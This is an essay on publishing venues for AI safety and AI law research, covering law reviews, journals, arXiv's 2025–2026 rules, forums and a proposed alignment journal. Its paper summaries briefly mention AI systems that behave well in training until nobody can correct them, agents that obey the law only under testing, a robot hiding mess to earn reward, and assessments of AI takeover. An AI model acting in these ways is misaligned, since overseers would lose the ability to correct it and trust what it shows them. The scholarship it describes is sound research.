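Authors send an article to dozens of law reviews at once. Journals in other fields prohibit this, but it suits law, which has hundreds of journals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Timing of the Law Review Submission Process* points out that trying them one after another could take years.

Most law reviews that close for part of the year reopen for two submission seasons, starting around 1 February and 1 August, and just over half of a year's submissions arrive in the six weeks after those dates. Editors at the Vanderbilt Law Review read articles as they come in and stop when they have filled the season's places, so submitting early helps.

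In 2025, acceptances took 19 days on average. A first offer often starts a second round of decisions. Suppose an author sends the liability paper to 40 reviews on 1 February, and on 20 February a little-known one offers to publish it and gives the author a week to reply. The author then sends an expedited request to the 15 reviews they would prefer, telling them about the offer and asking them to decide before it expires. If one of the 15 makes an offer, the author can do the same with reviews that rank still higher, then accept one offer and withdraw the article everywhere else.

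Editors who receive dozens of submissions a day are tempted to treat another law review's offer to publish an article as a sign of its quality, according to Opinio Juris' *One View of the Sausage Factory* (2011). The NYU editors, however, say that requesting expedited review gives an article no competitive advantage, and that a deadline less than a week away may hurt its chances.

Vanderbilt publishes articles six to twelve months after accepting them. Student editors spend much of that time checking footnotes, often several hundred, against the sources. Authors usually post the draft on SSRN, a preprint server for law and the social sciences, where people can read and cite it long before the law review prints it. Readers can subscribe to new papers by subject. One of the articles described below is listed there under Cyberspace Law, Ethics and Computation Theory, among many other headings,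 so it can reach people who don't read law reviews.

### The odds of an offer

The George Washington Law Review had received more than 2,500 submissions for eight places by April 2025, according to a letter from its editors cited in *The Coming Law Review Shortage* (Fagan, 2025). That is about one place for every 312 articles, far worse odds than at any conference or philosophy journal described so far. But authors submit each article to so many reviews that most can still find a place somewhere. Fagan estimates that law reviews have about 5,600 places a year for about 5,000 articles. These figures are rough because Scholastica, a submission platform, declined to share its data.

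Authors therefore compete mainly for places in the well-known reviews. Fagan thinks student editors at these reviews rely heavily on an author's employer and earlier publications. He expects language models to raise the number of articles to about 8,000 a year without adding places, which would make editors rely on employer and publication record even more. Authors from outside law would then have to imitate the conventions that student editors recognise. Fagan sees more hope for them in symposium issues, where professors choose the contributors.

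### Regulating for the worst case

Noam Kolt was a doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto when the *Washington University Law Review* published his article on rare, extreme harms from AI. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that companies have too little reason to prevent such harms because most of the damage would fall on others. He finds that American and European proposals concentrate on harm to individuals and do not adequately address general-purpose systems, misuse, or damage to institutions such as elections.

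Kolt's five principles for regulators are to anticipate large-scale harm, use several unrelated strategies so that one failure does not defeat them all, choose measures that can grow with the industry, keep testing new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. He assumes that AI systems can acquire abilities suddenly and that more capable systems are not necessarily safer.

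### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves and require agents in high-stakes settings to be designed to refuse illegal actions. A human official may refuse a government's illegal order, but an AI agent built only to be loyal would carry it out. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent this, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. The paper compares its proposal to the invention of the corporation, which also gave legal duties to something that is not human.

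They assume that companies will build agents able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and that these agents will understand ordinary legal language well enough to apply it. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code.

### Contract rights for machines

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) that AI systems as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because this would make them less likely to attack us.

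They use game theory. In an invented example, humans and an AI each get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1. If trade adds 4 to what each side gets from peace, peace is worth 7, more than the 5 from attacking alone. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so trade helps only if each side has reason to expect peace from the other.

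Contract rights make the trade possible, because neither side would deliver first without a way to enforce the bargain. Salib and Goldstein assume an AI that is at least partly misaligned, plans strategically and responds rationally to rewards. They also assume that humans will still have something to sell, and argue that this could remain true for a long time even if AI becomes better than humans at every task.

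### From working paper to print

Gabriel Weil's working paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is the closest of these works to the liability paper. Weil points out that nobody could pay compensation after a true catastrophe, so the prospect of a lawsuit would not deter a developer from risking one. He proposes adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse.

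Suppose a developer takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. If there is also a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller accident of the same type, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for that accident to make the developer face the full expected cost. The calculation is easy, but it requires an estimate of the 1-in-10,000 chance. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil asked technical researchers to help estimate such numbers. He also suggested that regulators use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how much insurance a developer must buy.

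Weil spent about six months on the 80-page draft, according to his summary of it, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The draft has taken far longer to reach print than the others. A footnote in Salib and Goldstein's article lists it as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, under a new title that doesn't mention catastrophe.

| Article | Working paper | Published | Interval |
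|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt | March 2023 | April 2024 | 13 months |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | May 2025 | September 2025 | 4 months |
| Salib and Goldstein | August 2024 | June 2026 | 22 months |
| Weil | By April 2024 | Due in 2027 | More than 2½ years |

The time from working paper to publication in the *Fordham Law Review* looks short because the review had already accepted *Law-Following AI* when O'Keefe announced the working paper. He had first set out parts of the idea in 2022, in posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research.

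A long wait for publication hurts some articles more than others. Kolt's published article cites the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act in its footnotes. Before the article appeared, European legislators had added duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which partly filled one of the gaps he identified. Salib and Goldstein used the delay to update their article, which cites AI models released in 2026. Weil did not need to wait for a law review to find an audience. He presented his framework at Harvard in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

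### Technical claims without a technical reviewer

Salib defends the student system, though only weakly. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he says that peer reviewers push authors towards narrow topics and can block unfashionable ideas, whereas several dozen bright generalists may discuss a law review article together. He thought his own article "might not even get published" and was surprised when a leading review accepted it. A paper that three specialists would each reject for different reasons has a better chance with generalist student editors.

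The same readers can miss technical problems. In the published abstract, Salib and Goldstein write that human-level systems will be misaligned "by default". In an earlier draft, they say only that leading researchers agree some of these systems will likely be misaligned. Many machine learning reviewers would have asked for evidence for the stronger version. In the introduction, they also report that AI researchers put the chance of losing control of AI, with extinction or a similar outcome, at about 19%. That is the mean answer in the survey they cite, and the median was 10%. A student who checks the footnote will find the 19%, but may not know to ask whether the mean or the median is more informative.

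Kolt's article has a similar weakness. He compares sudden gains in ability to water freezing or boiling, and cites a paper that questions whether such jumps are real only in a footnote. Machine learning researchers have argued about this at length, because a smooth improvement can look sudden if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. His case for preparing for surprises does not depend on whether the jumps are real, but a technical reviewer would probably have wanted the dispute in the main text.

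All these authors looked for technical criticism themselves. Kolt presented his draft at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. O'Keefe and colleagues thank several AI safety researchers, including Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. Salib found that law professors asked whether an AI has a stable enough identity to be held to a contract, while people who work on existential risk asked how much computing power would limit AI labour. Each audience raised questions that the other might have missed, and a mixed panel of reviewers would raise both kinds.

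The article by O'Keefe and colleagues received further scrutiny after the *Fordham Law Review* had accepted it. In August 2025, the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe works, brought together more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields for a workshop on law-following AI (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examined whether the proposal is legally sound and technically feasible, and warned that an agent might obey the law during tests and break it later. A peer reviewer could have raised that objection before the law review accepted the article.

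Some reviews ask professors for advice. Northwestern's has a peer review board, for example, but Fagan says such arrangements rarely last because the student editors change every year and want to keep control. The researchers on the liability paper would do better to test the 200 tasks themselves, present the results at a non-archival workshop, and fix what the technical audience criticises before submitting the legal article in February.

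### Policy, futures and risk journals

Journals of public policy, futures studies and risk analysis use ordinary peer review and require that a paper be submitted to only one journal at a time. Their reviewers are used to evidence that combines expert judgement, historical comparison and simple models, so these journals suit the strategic forecasts that rarely appear at AI conferences. In 2022, for instance, *Futures* published "The transformative potential of artificial intelligence", in which Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguish degrees of social change that AI might bring, up to change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

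"Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows that a tolerant journal can publish a paper that falls between fields. It is a short piece of game theory about a hypothetical disaster, with no data. It came out in 2013 as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later in *AI & Society*, which has published engineers, philosophers and social scientists since the 1980s.

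In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability of avoiding disaster. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by 0.3 on the same scale. If each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the team behind will drop almost any precaution to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then lower its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each thinks a rival's safe success would be half as good as its own, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Surprisingly, teams in the model can take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

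An economist could check this proof in an afternoon, but people who know the industry are better placed to judge whether real companies can trade safety for speed so simply. A journal with a wide range of contributors can ask both to review the paper.

*Risk Analysis* has recently published work on catastrophic AI risk too. In its 2025 volume, Seth Baum assesses whether large language models could take over the world. He compares the abilities that earlier theorists thought a takeover would need with those of the models then available, and finds that the models fall well short. AI has advanced so fast since then that his list of abilities will probably stay useful longer than his verdict. In the same volume, Jonas Schuett argues that leading AI developers need an internal audit team that reports to the board, so that directors do not depend on managers' account of the risks. Schuett borrowed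 the idea from corporate governance, and reviewers who study risk management in other industries were well placed to judge it.

### A survey of AI risk in a physics journal

The physics journal *Physica Scripta* published "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a long survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, at the end of 2014. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had released an earlier version of the survey as a technical report in 2013.

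Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals into three groups. Society could act, for example by regulating research. Developers could restrict a system from outside, for example by confining it to a closed computer. Or they could design its goals and reasoning so that it is safe without such restrictions. The survey covers law, ethics and computer science. Much of what it reviews had appeared only in reports and online essays, so it gave later academics a peer-reviewed article to cite for those ideas.

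Few of the journal's physicist readers need the survey, and a policy researcher would not look for it there. People can still find it easily by searching for the title or following a citation, but a hiring committee may wonder why it was not in a computing or policy journal. An unlikely journal is a reasonable last resort for a survey, which people look up when they need it, but a poor choice for a new argument that needs critics.

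### The policy pages of *Science*

*Science* publishes short policy articles in its Policy Forum section. "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" appeared there in May 2024, about seven months after a preprint. Its 25 authors call on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want governments to prepare rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capability levels, an idea close to the liability paper's 60% threshold.

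The first three authors, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and their co-author Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, had won a Nobel prize. The last two authors, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, were early in their careers and probably could not have placed the same four pages in *Science* on their own. The senior authors also added substance, because a policy recommendation rests partly on the judgement of those who make it, and agreement among leading scientists from several countries is itself news. The article also came out just before governments met in Seoul to discuss AI safety.

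Other Policy Forum articles on AI fit this pattern. In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that governments stop developers from building the most dangerous kinds of long-term planning agents. Rishi Bommasani and a large group of prominent scholars wrote in 2025 about how evidence should guide AI policy, and recommended protecting outside researchers who test models. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, including Bostrom and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, warned that groups of AI agents posing as people could manipulate public debate. *Science* does not publish its rejections, so outsiders cannot tell how often it turns down less famous authors.

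Salib and Goldstein had 88 pages for their proposal, while a Policy Forum article has only a few. That is enough space to state a position and direct readers to the evidence, but a scheme as detailed as Weil's damages formula would also need a longer paper.

### Credit for authors outside law and policy

Even an article in a famous law review can be a weak credential for a computer scientist or philosopher, because their departments look for peer review and students choose what law reviews publish. Even Salib waited until he had mostly finished what he calls a "pretty normal-looking tenure package" before turning fully to this subject. A philosopher without tenure would do well to ask the department whether a law review article will count before spending a year on one.

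An article in *Science* impresses nearly every department, but a committee may note that a Policy Forum piece is not a research paper and ask what one of 25 authors contributed. *Physica Scripta* is refereed, but few people who evaluate AI governance specialists will know the journal.

A journal such as *Risk Analysis* may be the best compromise for the liability paper's two authors. Like a TMLR article, a paper there could count for both of them, though a computing department would value it less than a leading conference paper. They would have to cut most of the case law.

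## Releasing a paper on arXiv or online without peer review

Law professors usually post a draft on SSRN while student editors consider it, and computer scientists post theirs on arXiv. Some authors post a paper online and never submit it to a venue. ArXiv hosts more than three million papers and is free for authors and readers, but papers that argue for a view have been much harder to post there since October 2025.

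### How arXiv screens a paper

Authors choose a subject category, such as machine learning (cs.LG) or artificial intelligence (cs.AI). ArXiv has no general category for philosophy or law. The closest match is Computers and Society (cs.CY), which covers computer ethics, public policy and the legal side of computing. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised alignment researchers to post conceptual and philosophical papers mainly in cs.CY, and technical deep learning papers in categories such as cs.LG. Moderators can move a paper that is in the wrong category.

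Until January 2026, an email address from a reputable university or research institution was enough for a first submission. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. ArXiv's help page *How do I become an endorser?* explains that endorsers typically need two to five papers submitted to arXiv between three months and five years ago. They must know the author or look at the paper, and check that the paper suits the field, but they don't have to check that it is correct.

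The computer scientist who co-wrote the liability paper could easily submit it to arXiv, but a law professor writing alone would need an endorser, perhaps one of the computer scientists whose work the paper cites.

Volunteer moderators who specialise in the field then decide whether to post the paper. They mostly glance at the title and abstract, according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). Papers by established authors with a clean record usually go through, and new authors get a closer look. Moderators hold a smaller number of papers for further checks. They can decline work that lacks originality or significance, research proposals, and papers with extraneous political statements. A moderator who reads only the abstract of a governance proposal could mistake it for a research proposal or judge its political content extraneous.

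arXiv's staff and moderators give no feedback on submissions, so authors seldom learn why a paper was declined. Decisions on appeal are final and also come without feedback. In some cases arXiv will consider an appeal only after a conventional journal has accepted the paper, and it may still reject the appeal.

### Peer review before the preprint

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review papers (surveys of existing research) and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review, and that authors must send proof. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". ArXiv was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". It described the change as stricter enforcement of an old practice, since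 it had always been selective about accepting such papers.

For these papers, the rule removes the main advantage of a preprint, which is that authors can publicly date an idea and get criticism before peer review is finished. Workshop acceptance is quicker to get, but arXiv does not count it as proof of peer review.

Papers on the formal theory of agents contain theorems, so the rule should not affect them. A governance proposal like the liability paper is a position paper by almost any definition. Its authors could post it on arXiv after publishing it at AIES or in ICML's position track, but acceptance by a student-run law review might not count as peer review.

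Moderators' decisions on conceptual arguments are harder to predict. One moderator might treat an analysis of the word "capability" as original research, while another might treat it as a position paper. A strategic forecast will probably be accepted if it fits a model to data, but probably not if it relies on expert judgement and historical comparison. ArXiv's other sections, such as economics and statistics, had no such rule when arXiv announced it, though arXiv said they might adopt one. If an author submits a governance paper to one of those sections to avoid the rule, a moderator may move it to computer science.

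In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated how many papers the rule covers. They used a language model to classify arXiv papers from their titles and abstracts, with reviews, surveys and position papers combined into one class.

| arXiv category | Review, survey and position papers |
|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% |
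| Computer Vision | 2.4% |

The rule therefore most affects the category where Hendrycks told authors to put conceptual work. Elazar and Antoniak also found that papers about safety are much more likely than average to be reviews or position papers. They write that Computers and Society could lose half its papers, but that is an upper limit, since authors can still post a paper once a venue has accepted it. Their classifier did well on a hand-labelled test set, but they chose the test papers by searching for words like "survey" or "experimental", so it may be less reliable on a philosophical argument that uses no such words.

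They also doubt the reason for the rule. By their estimate, language models generated 21.4% of review papers and 14.0% of other computer science papers from 2023 to 2025. But because there are far more of the other papers, they include almost six times as many generated papers as the reviews do. This is a good objection if arXiv wanted to keep out AI-generated text. It is weaker if arXiv wanted to save moderators' time, because it can refuse reviews as a class but can't refuse all other research.

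Some authors have looked for other places to post. Stanford's library told the university's computer scientists they could put reviews and position papers in the Stanford Digital Repository and get a DOI immediately. Others have objected to the principle. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who campaigns for open science, argues that people who set out to free research from gatekeepers are now accidentally building journals.

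### Suspensions and monthly limits

Authors who submit unchecked AI-generated text can lose access to arXiv for a year. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, announced the penalty in May 2026 and said that anyone who received it would then need "a reputable peer-reviewed venue" to accept each paper before posting it. In July, Sigurðsson described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), saying that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition only in some cases and typically lifts it after three papers.

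ArXiv suspends authors only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover chatbot instruction to fill in the real numbers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to the submission. This is particularly risky for interdisciplinary teams. If a law professor cites a case that a chatbot invented, the computer scientist may not notice, and both could be unable to post for a year.

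Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited authors to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that monthly submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Few philosophers or lawyers write three papers a month, so the cap matters much less to them than the rule on position papers. But declined submissions count towards the cap, so an author who submits a paper that arXiv might decline risks using up part of their allowance.

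### Refused papers and the cost of conversion

ArXiv also turned away alignment research before these rules existed. In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published an analysis of "grokking" on the Alignment Forum. A small neural network learning a form of addition first memorises the examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new sums right. Nanda found that the trained network adds by turning the numbers into rotations around a circle, and that this mechanism develops gradually before the sudden improvement.

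Nanda first submitted a PDF printed straight from the web page, and arXiv refused it. Hendrycks thought this was largely because of the formatting, and had heard that Dietterich liked the content. Nanda then had the post converted to LaTeX, the typesetting system most computer scientists use, for about $200. ArXiv refused that version too, without explanation. An expanded paper with three more co-authors, "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability", appeared on arXiv in January 2023, and ICLR accepted it that year. The research was evidently good enough for a leading conference, but arXiv's moderators had seen a less developed version.

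arXiv similarly refused Steven Byrnes's book-length series of posts on the safety of AI that works like a brain. Byrnes could only guess at the reasons, which might have been the single-column PDF made without LaTeX, the casual tone and some funny pictures, or the content, which was interdisciplinary "in a weird way" and had little mathematics. Byrnes instead posted it on OSF, a free repository run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science.

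Both accounts come from an online discussion about whether alignment researchers should use arXiv, and people with a grievance are more likely to join such a discussion. Other participants had no trouble. The mathematician David Holmes had posted 28 papers without any delays, although none were in computer science. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, had posted papers without a university affiliation.

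Manheim and Issa Rice also recorded how long it took to turn a forum post into a paper. Rice had spent perhaps 20 hours writing the post, which was about why people work on agent foundations, and much longer reading and thinking beforehand. Rice then logged 89 hours converting it, and Manheim spent another 20 to 60, so the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post. Manheim thought the extra text, figures and citations had improved the paper, but that the more scholarly style and the time they spent struggling with LaTeX margins had not.

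Hendrycks suggested that a post probably shouldn't go on arXiv if it took less than about 300 hours of work. Rice and Manheim's paper took roughly half that, and arXiv posted it in its Computers and Society category.

### Influential papers without a journal

Some of the best-known papers in AI safety never appeared in a reviewed venue. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used a cleaning robot to describe five ways a system could go wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover one up. The paper suggested experiments for each problem, which machine learning researchers could start on without accepting any view about superintelligence.

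"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, came out on arXiv and as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. It points out that training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. An AI system like this might understand that it is in training and behave well until nobody can correct it, which Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment. The paper contains no experiments, but researchers now routinely use its terms.

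"Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a partial exception. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true. Suppose each distant digit of pi has a share that pays out if the digit is a 7. If these shares kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could profit steadily by selling them, because only about one in ten would pay out. The paper's algorithm sets prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. Its prices for these shares must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient strategy can predict the digits.

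A short version passed peer review and appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. The full paper runs to more than 100 pages and remained a preprint.

"Logical Induction" would have no difficulty with arXiv's current rule because it contains theorems. Moderators could well class the other two as position papers and ask for proof of peer review. These three papers do not show that new authors can do without venues, because "Concrete Problems" had several authors at famous laboratories, and preprints that went unnoticed have been forgotten.

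### The case for skipping review

Soon after explaining how the Singularity Institute could publish in journals, Muehlhauser (2011) gave four reasons against it in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that articles on websites seemed to have had more attention and influence than the same authors' journal articles. Journal articles also took a lot of time, money and expertise, and their authors had to get past biased reviewers and an aversion to novelty. Finally, it was easier to work with established academics who had already overcome these obstacles, as his colleague Carl Shulman was doing.

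The first reason supports putting papers online, but authors can also publish them in a journal, and as one reader pointed out, Bostrom did both. The last reason still relies on journal articles, but under someone else's name. By 2012 Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his posts.

That year, another contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site where Muehlhauser had posted, argued that papers were a terrible way to discuss ideas about AI risk. New ideas build on one another, so a year's delay at each step slows the whole discussion. When Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on the site, Yudkowsky answered at similar length in about three weeks. The contributor added that most papers are paywalled, few people read them, and academia rewards conformity.

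Muehlhauser replied that hardly anyone used papers for discussion. He had just spent three hours talking about AI safety with Yudkowsky and two others, and they had covered more than a 20-page paper could. He valued papers because they forced him to write clearly and cite the evidence. By contrast, he said, readers of an online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check. The institute also posted its papers online when they were written, so readers did not have to wait for the journal.

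This seems right, and it answers most of the complaint about speed. But arXiv's October rule has weakened that answer for computer science, because researchers can no longer post position papers there before peer review.

Some researchers also worry that publication could spread dangerous findings. A method that makes a system safer might also make it more capable, and a detailed account of how to misuse a system could help criminals. This risk is a reason to keep some work private, but a poor reason to choose a preprint over a journal, since anyone can download a preprint the day it appears. Peer review gives a few people the chance to notice a danger before the public sees the paper, although it also means sending the manuscript to strangers.

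### What reviewers can catch

In a comment on Muehlhauser's 2011 post, a reader made the best case for peer review. Authors who post on their own websites can claim almost anything, misdescribe other people's positions, and cite only the studies that suit them. Specialists will notice, but readers from other fields often can't, and interdisciplinary papers have many such readers. For example, a machine learning researcher reading a paper on liability cannot tell whether it leaves out the main cases against strict liability.

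Manheim gives his own paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" as an example. He posted it to arXiv and later judged it poorly researched, because Paul Christiano and others had already gone further on the same topics. A reviewer who knew the literature could have noticed this, but checking for it was not the moderators' job.

Sigurðsson says multiple studies have found that most papers change little in peer review, which suggests that authors lose little by skipping it. But he adds that a tiny change, such as inserting the word "no", can have a large effect. Expecting a review can also improve a paper, even if the review never happens, because authors may check their sources more carefully.

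Supporters of preprints often mention Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers he posted only on arXiv in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians checked the proof over several years, and some published detailed versions of it. They had a strong reason to make the effort and could agree on what counts as an error. Experts would agree much less about what counts as an error in a proposal for a liability rule. Comments on the Alignment Forum can provide quick and expert criticism, but readers comment on what interests them, whereas a journal editor has to find reviewers for dull papers too.

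### Reports, SSRN, PhilPapers and OSF

Authors who can't or don't want to use arXiv have several alternatives.

| Place | Screening | Permanence | How readers find papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Endorsement and volunteer moderators | Keeps posted papers on record | Google Scholar and daily subject lists |
| SSRN | Staff check that work is scholarly | Authors can take papers down | Google Scholar and subject mailings |
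| PhilPapers | Light | Stable archive for uploaded papers | Philosophy's main index |
| OSF | Varies between its services | DOI, and a public record if withdrawn | Google Scholar |
| Institute website | Up to the institute | Lasts as long as someone maintains the site | Web search and the institute's own readers |

Indexing matters most for authors who want to influence policy. A former research consultant who summarised evidence for governments and companies reported that such summaries almost always left out anything that was not in Google Scholar or a publication repository. A forum post with thousands of readers may therefore never reach civil servants through these summaries.

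The lighter screening elsewhere may not last. SocArXiv, a social science server on OSF, has also dealt with spam and AI-generated papers. Its moderators had no tool for sending papers to the right specialist, so they all looked at every paper. They have considered accepting fewer subjects.

Whether papers on arXiv remain available permanently depends partly on its funding. ArXiv ran a deficit of $297,000 in the 2025 fiscal year, which Cornell Tech covered, according to Physics Today (2026). ArXiv left Cornell University and became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2026, and has raised enough money for its expected needs over the first three years. The move did not immediately change how authors submit papers.

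Releasing a paper through an institute is less secure. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which first released "Racing to the Precipice", closed in 2024. Some influential reports had no fixed format, such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, which circulated as a set of Google Docs. This suited a draft but made the forecast awkward to cite.

An institute can, however, arrange a review that fits the paper. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%. Reviewers from philosophy, AI safety and other fields then wrote public comments, and many gave their own numbers for each premise,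 so readers could see where they disagreed. Few journals would review a forecast this way. But the institute chose the reviewers, and a promotion committee would probably not treat their comments as peer review.

Carlsmith posted the report to arXiv's Computers and Society category more than a year later. Under the October rule, a moderator might now ask whether a journal had accepted it.

SSRN is the easiest choice for the liability paper because law professors already look there. Few machine learning researchers will find it there, so the computer scientist should send it directly to people who work on capability tests.

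## Founding a journal for the field

Authors who post a paper online cannot count on anyone to review it. The founders of the Alignment Forum decided against starting a journal in 2018, and other AI risk researchers debated the idea in 2021, but the Alignment Journal was not announced until 2026. Its editors want theoretical and conceptual work that conferences often reject. For now, they are unlikely to review papers on governance.

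### Why the Alignment Forum's founders chose a website

According to the EA Forum, the team behind LessWrong opened a test version of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and officially launched it on 29 October, replacing the older Agent Foundations Forum. The founders wrote in their launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but they now expected a website to provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They also wanted the 50 to 100 people then working in the field to be able to discuss unfinished ideas without explaining the basics each time.

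Only members could post on the Forum directly. Everyone else could post on LessWrong, and a member could then promote a good post to the Forum.

Before the launch, 34 of the people invited to the test version said how often they wanted to see each kind of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). Theoretical alignment research scored 4.4. Forecasters rarely got into conferences, and there was not much demand for their work here either. Ordinary forecasting of advanced AI, with no special relevance to alignment, scored 2.2, or about one post every three or four months.

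The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that by about 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the forum. Posts averaged about 4.5 comments each, but no editor made sure that a qualified person read every post.

### The 2021 proposal

In *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), the researcher Adam Shimi argued that posts on the Forum rarely got feedback as deep as a proper review, and that the most useful comments were often in private Google Docs. Conference reviewers might be careful, Shimi argued, but they would seldom ask whether a paper helped with alignment. Shimi mainly had in mind papers such as "Risks from Learned Optimization" and "Logical Induction".

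Shimi suggested a journal whose editors would include one person from each big alignment lab and perhaps some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of alignment research. Authors would submit a separate document explaining how their work could help align AI and describing any dangers of publishing it. The reviews would appear with the paper. Nobody would be anonymous, because Shimi thought anonymity was impossible in such a small field.

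Shimi argued that a journal would not put researchers under pressure to publish, because such pressure comes from employers and funders, and none of the big alignment institutions was pushing for publications. If those institutions did not care about publications, though, the journal would give their researchers feedback but very little credit.

### Objections and replies

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, thought a journal's main job was to certify good work, and that only a respected journal could do this. In his view, a NeurIPS paper showed outsiders that safety research was sound, while a new journal would start with no more prestige than *Futures* and might attract ridicule. He recalled that people on Twitter had criticised Judea Pearl's *Journal of Causal Inference*, even though causal inference was a more advanced field than AI safety.

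Conferences were also becoming more open to safety research. Several had added safety keywords, and authors whose papers were accepted would review the next year's safety papers. Carey admitted that work like "Logical Induction" was still very hard to publish and that authors felt pressure to be more conventional, but thought belonging to a prestigious field was worth these drawbacks. Safety research at conferences did grow quickly, as Carey predicted, but by Silva and Oduro's count, agent foundations, the subject closest to "Logical Induction", stayed at about six to eight papers a year.

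Shimi mostly accepted Carey's position and proposed a smaller step. Forum members would earn a token for each review they wrote and could spend it on a review of one of their own posts. The scheme would provide feedback without needing prestige.

David Manheim, who had turned a forum post into an arXiv paper, worried that a separate journal would isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI and do little for their careers. Shimi replied that computer scientists get their prestige from conferences and often publish a longer version of a conference paper in a journal afterwards, so they could use both. This works for papers that NeurIPS would accept, but Shimi wanted the journal largely for papers that NeurIPS would reject. Shimi's answer also doesn't help philosophers, who would have to choose between the new journal and an established one.

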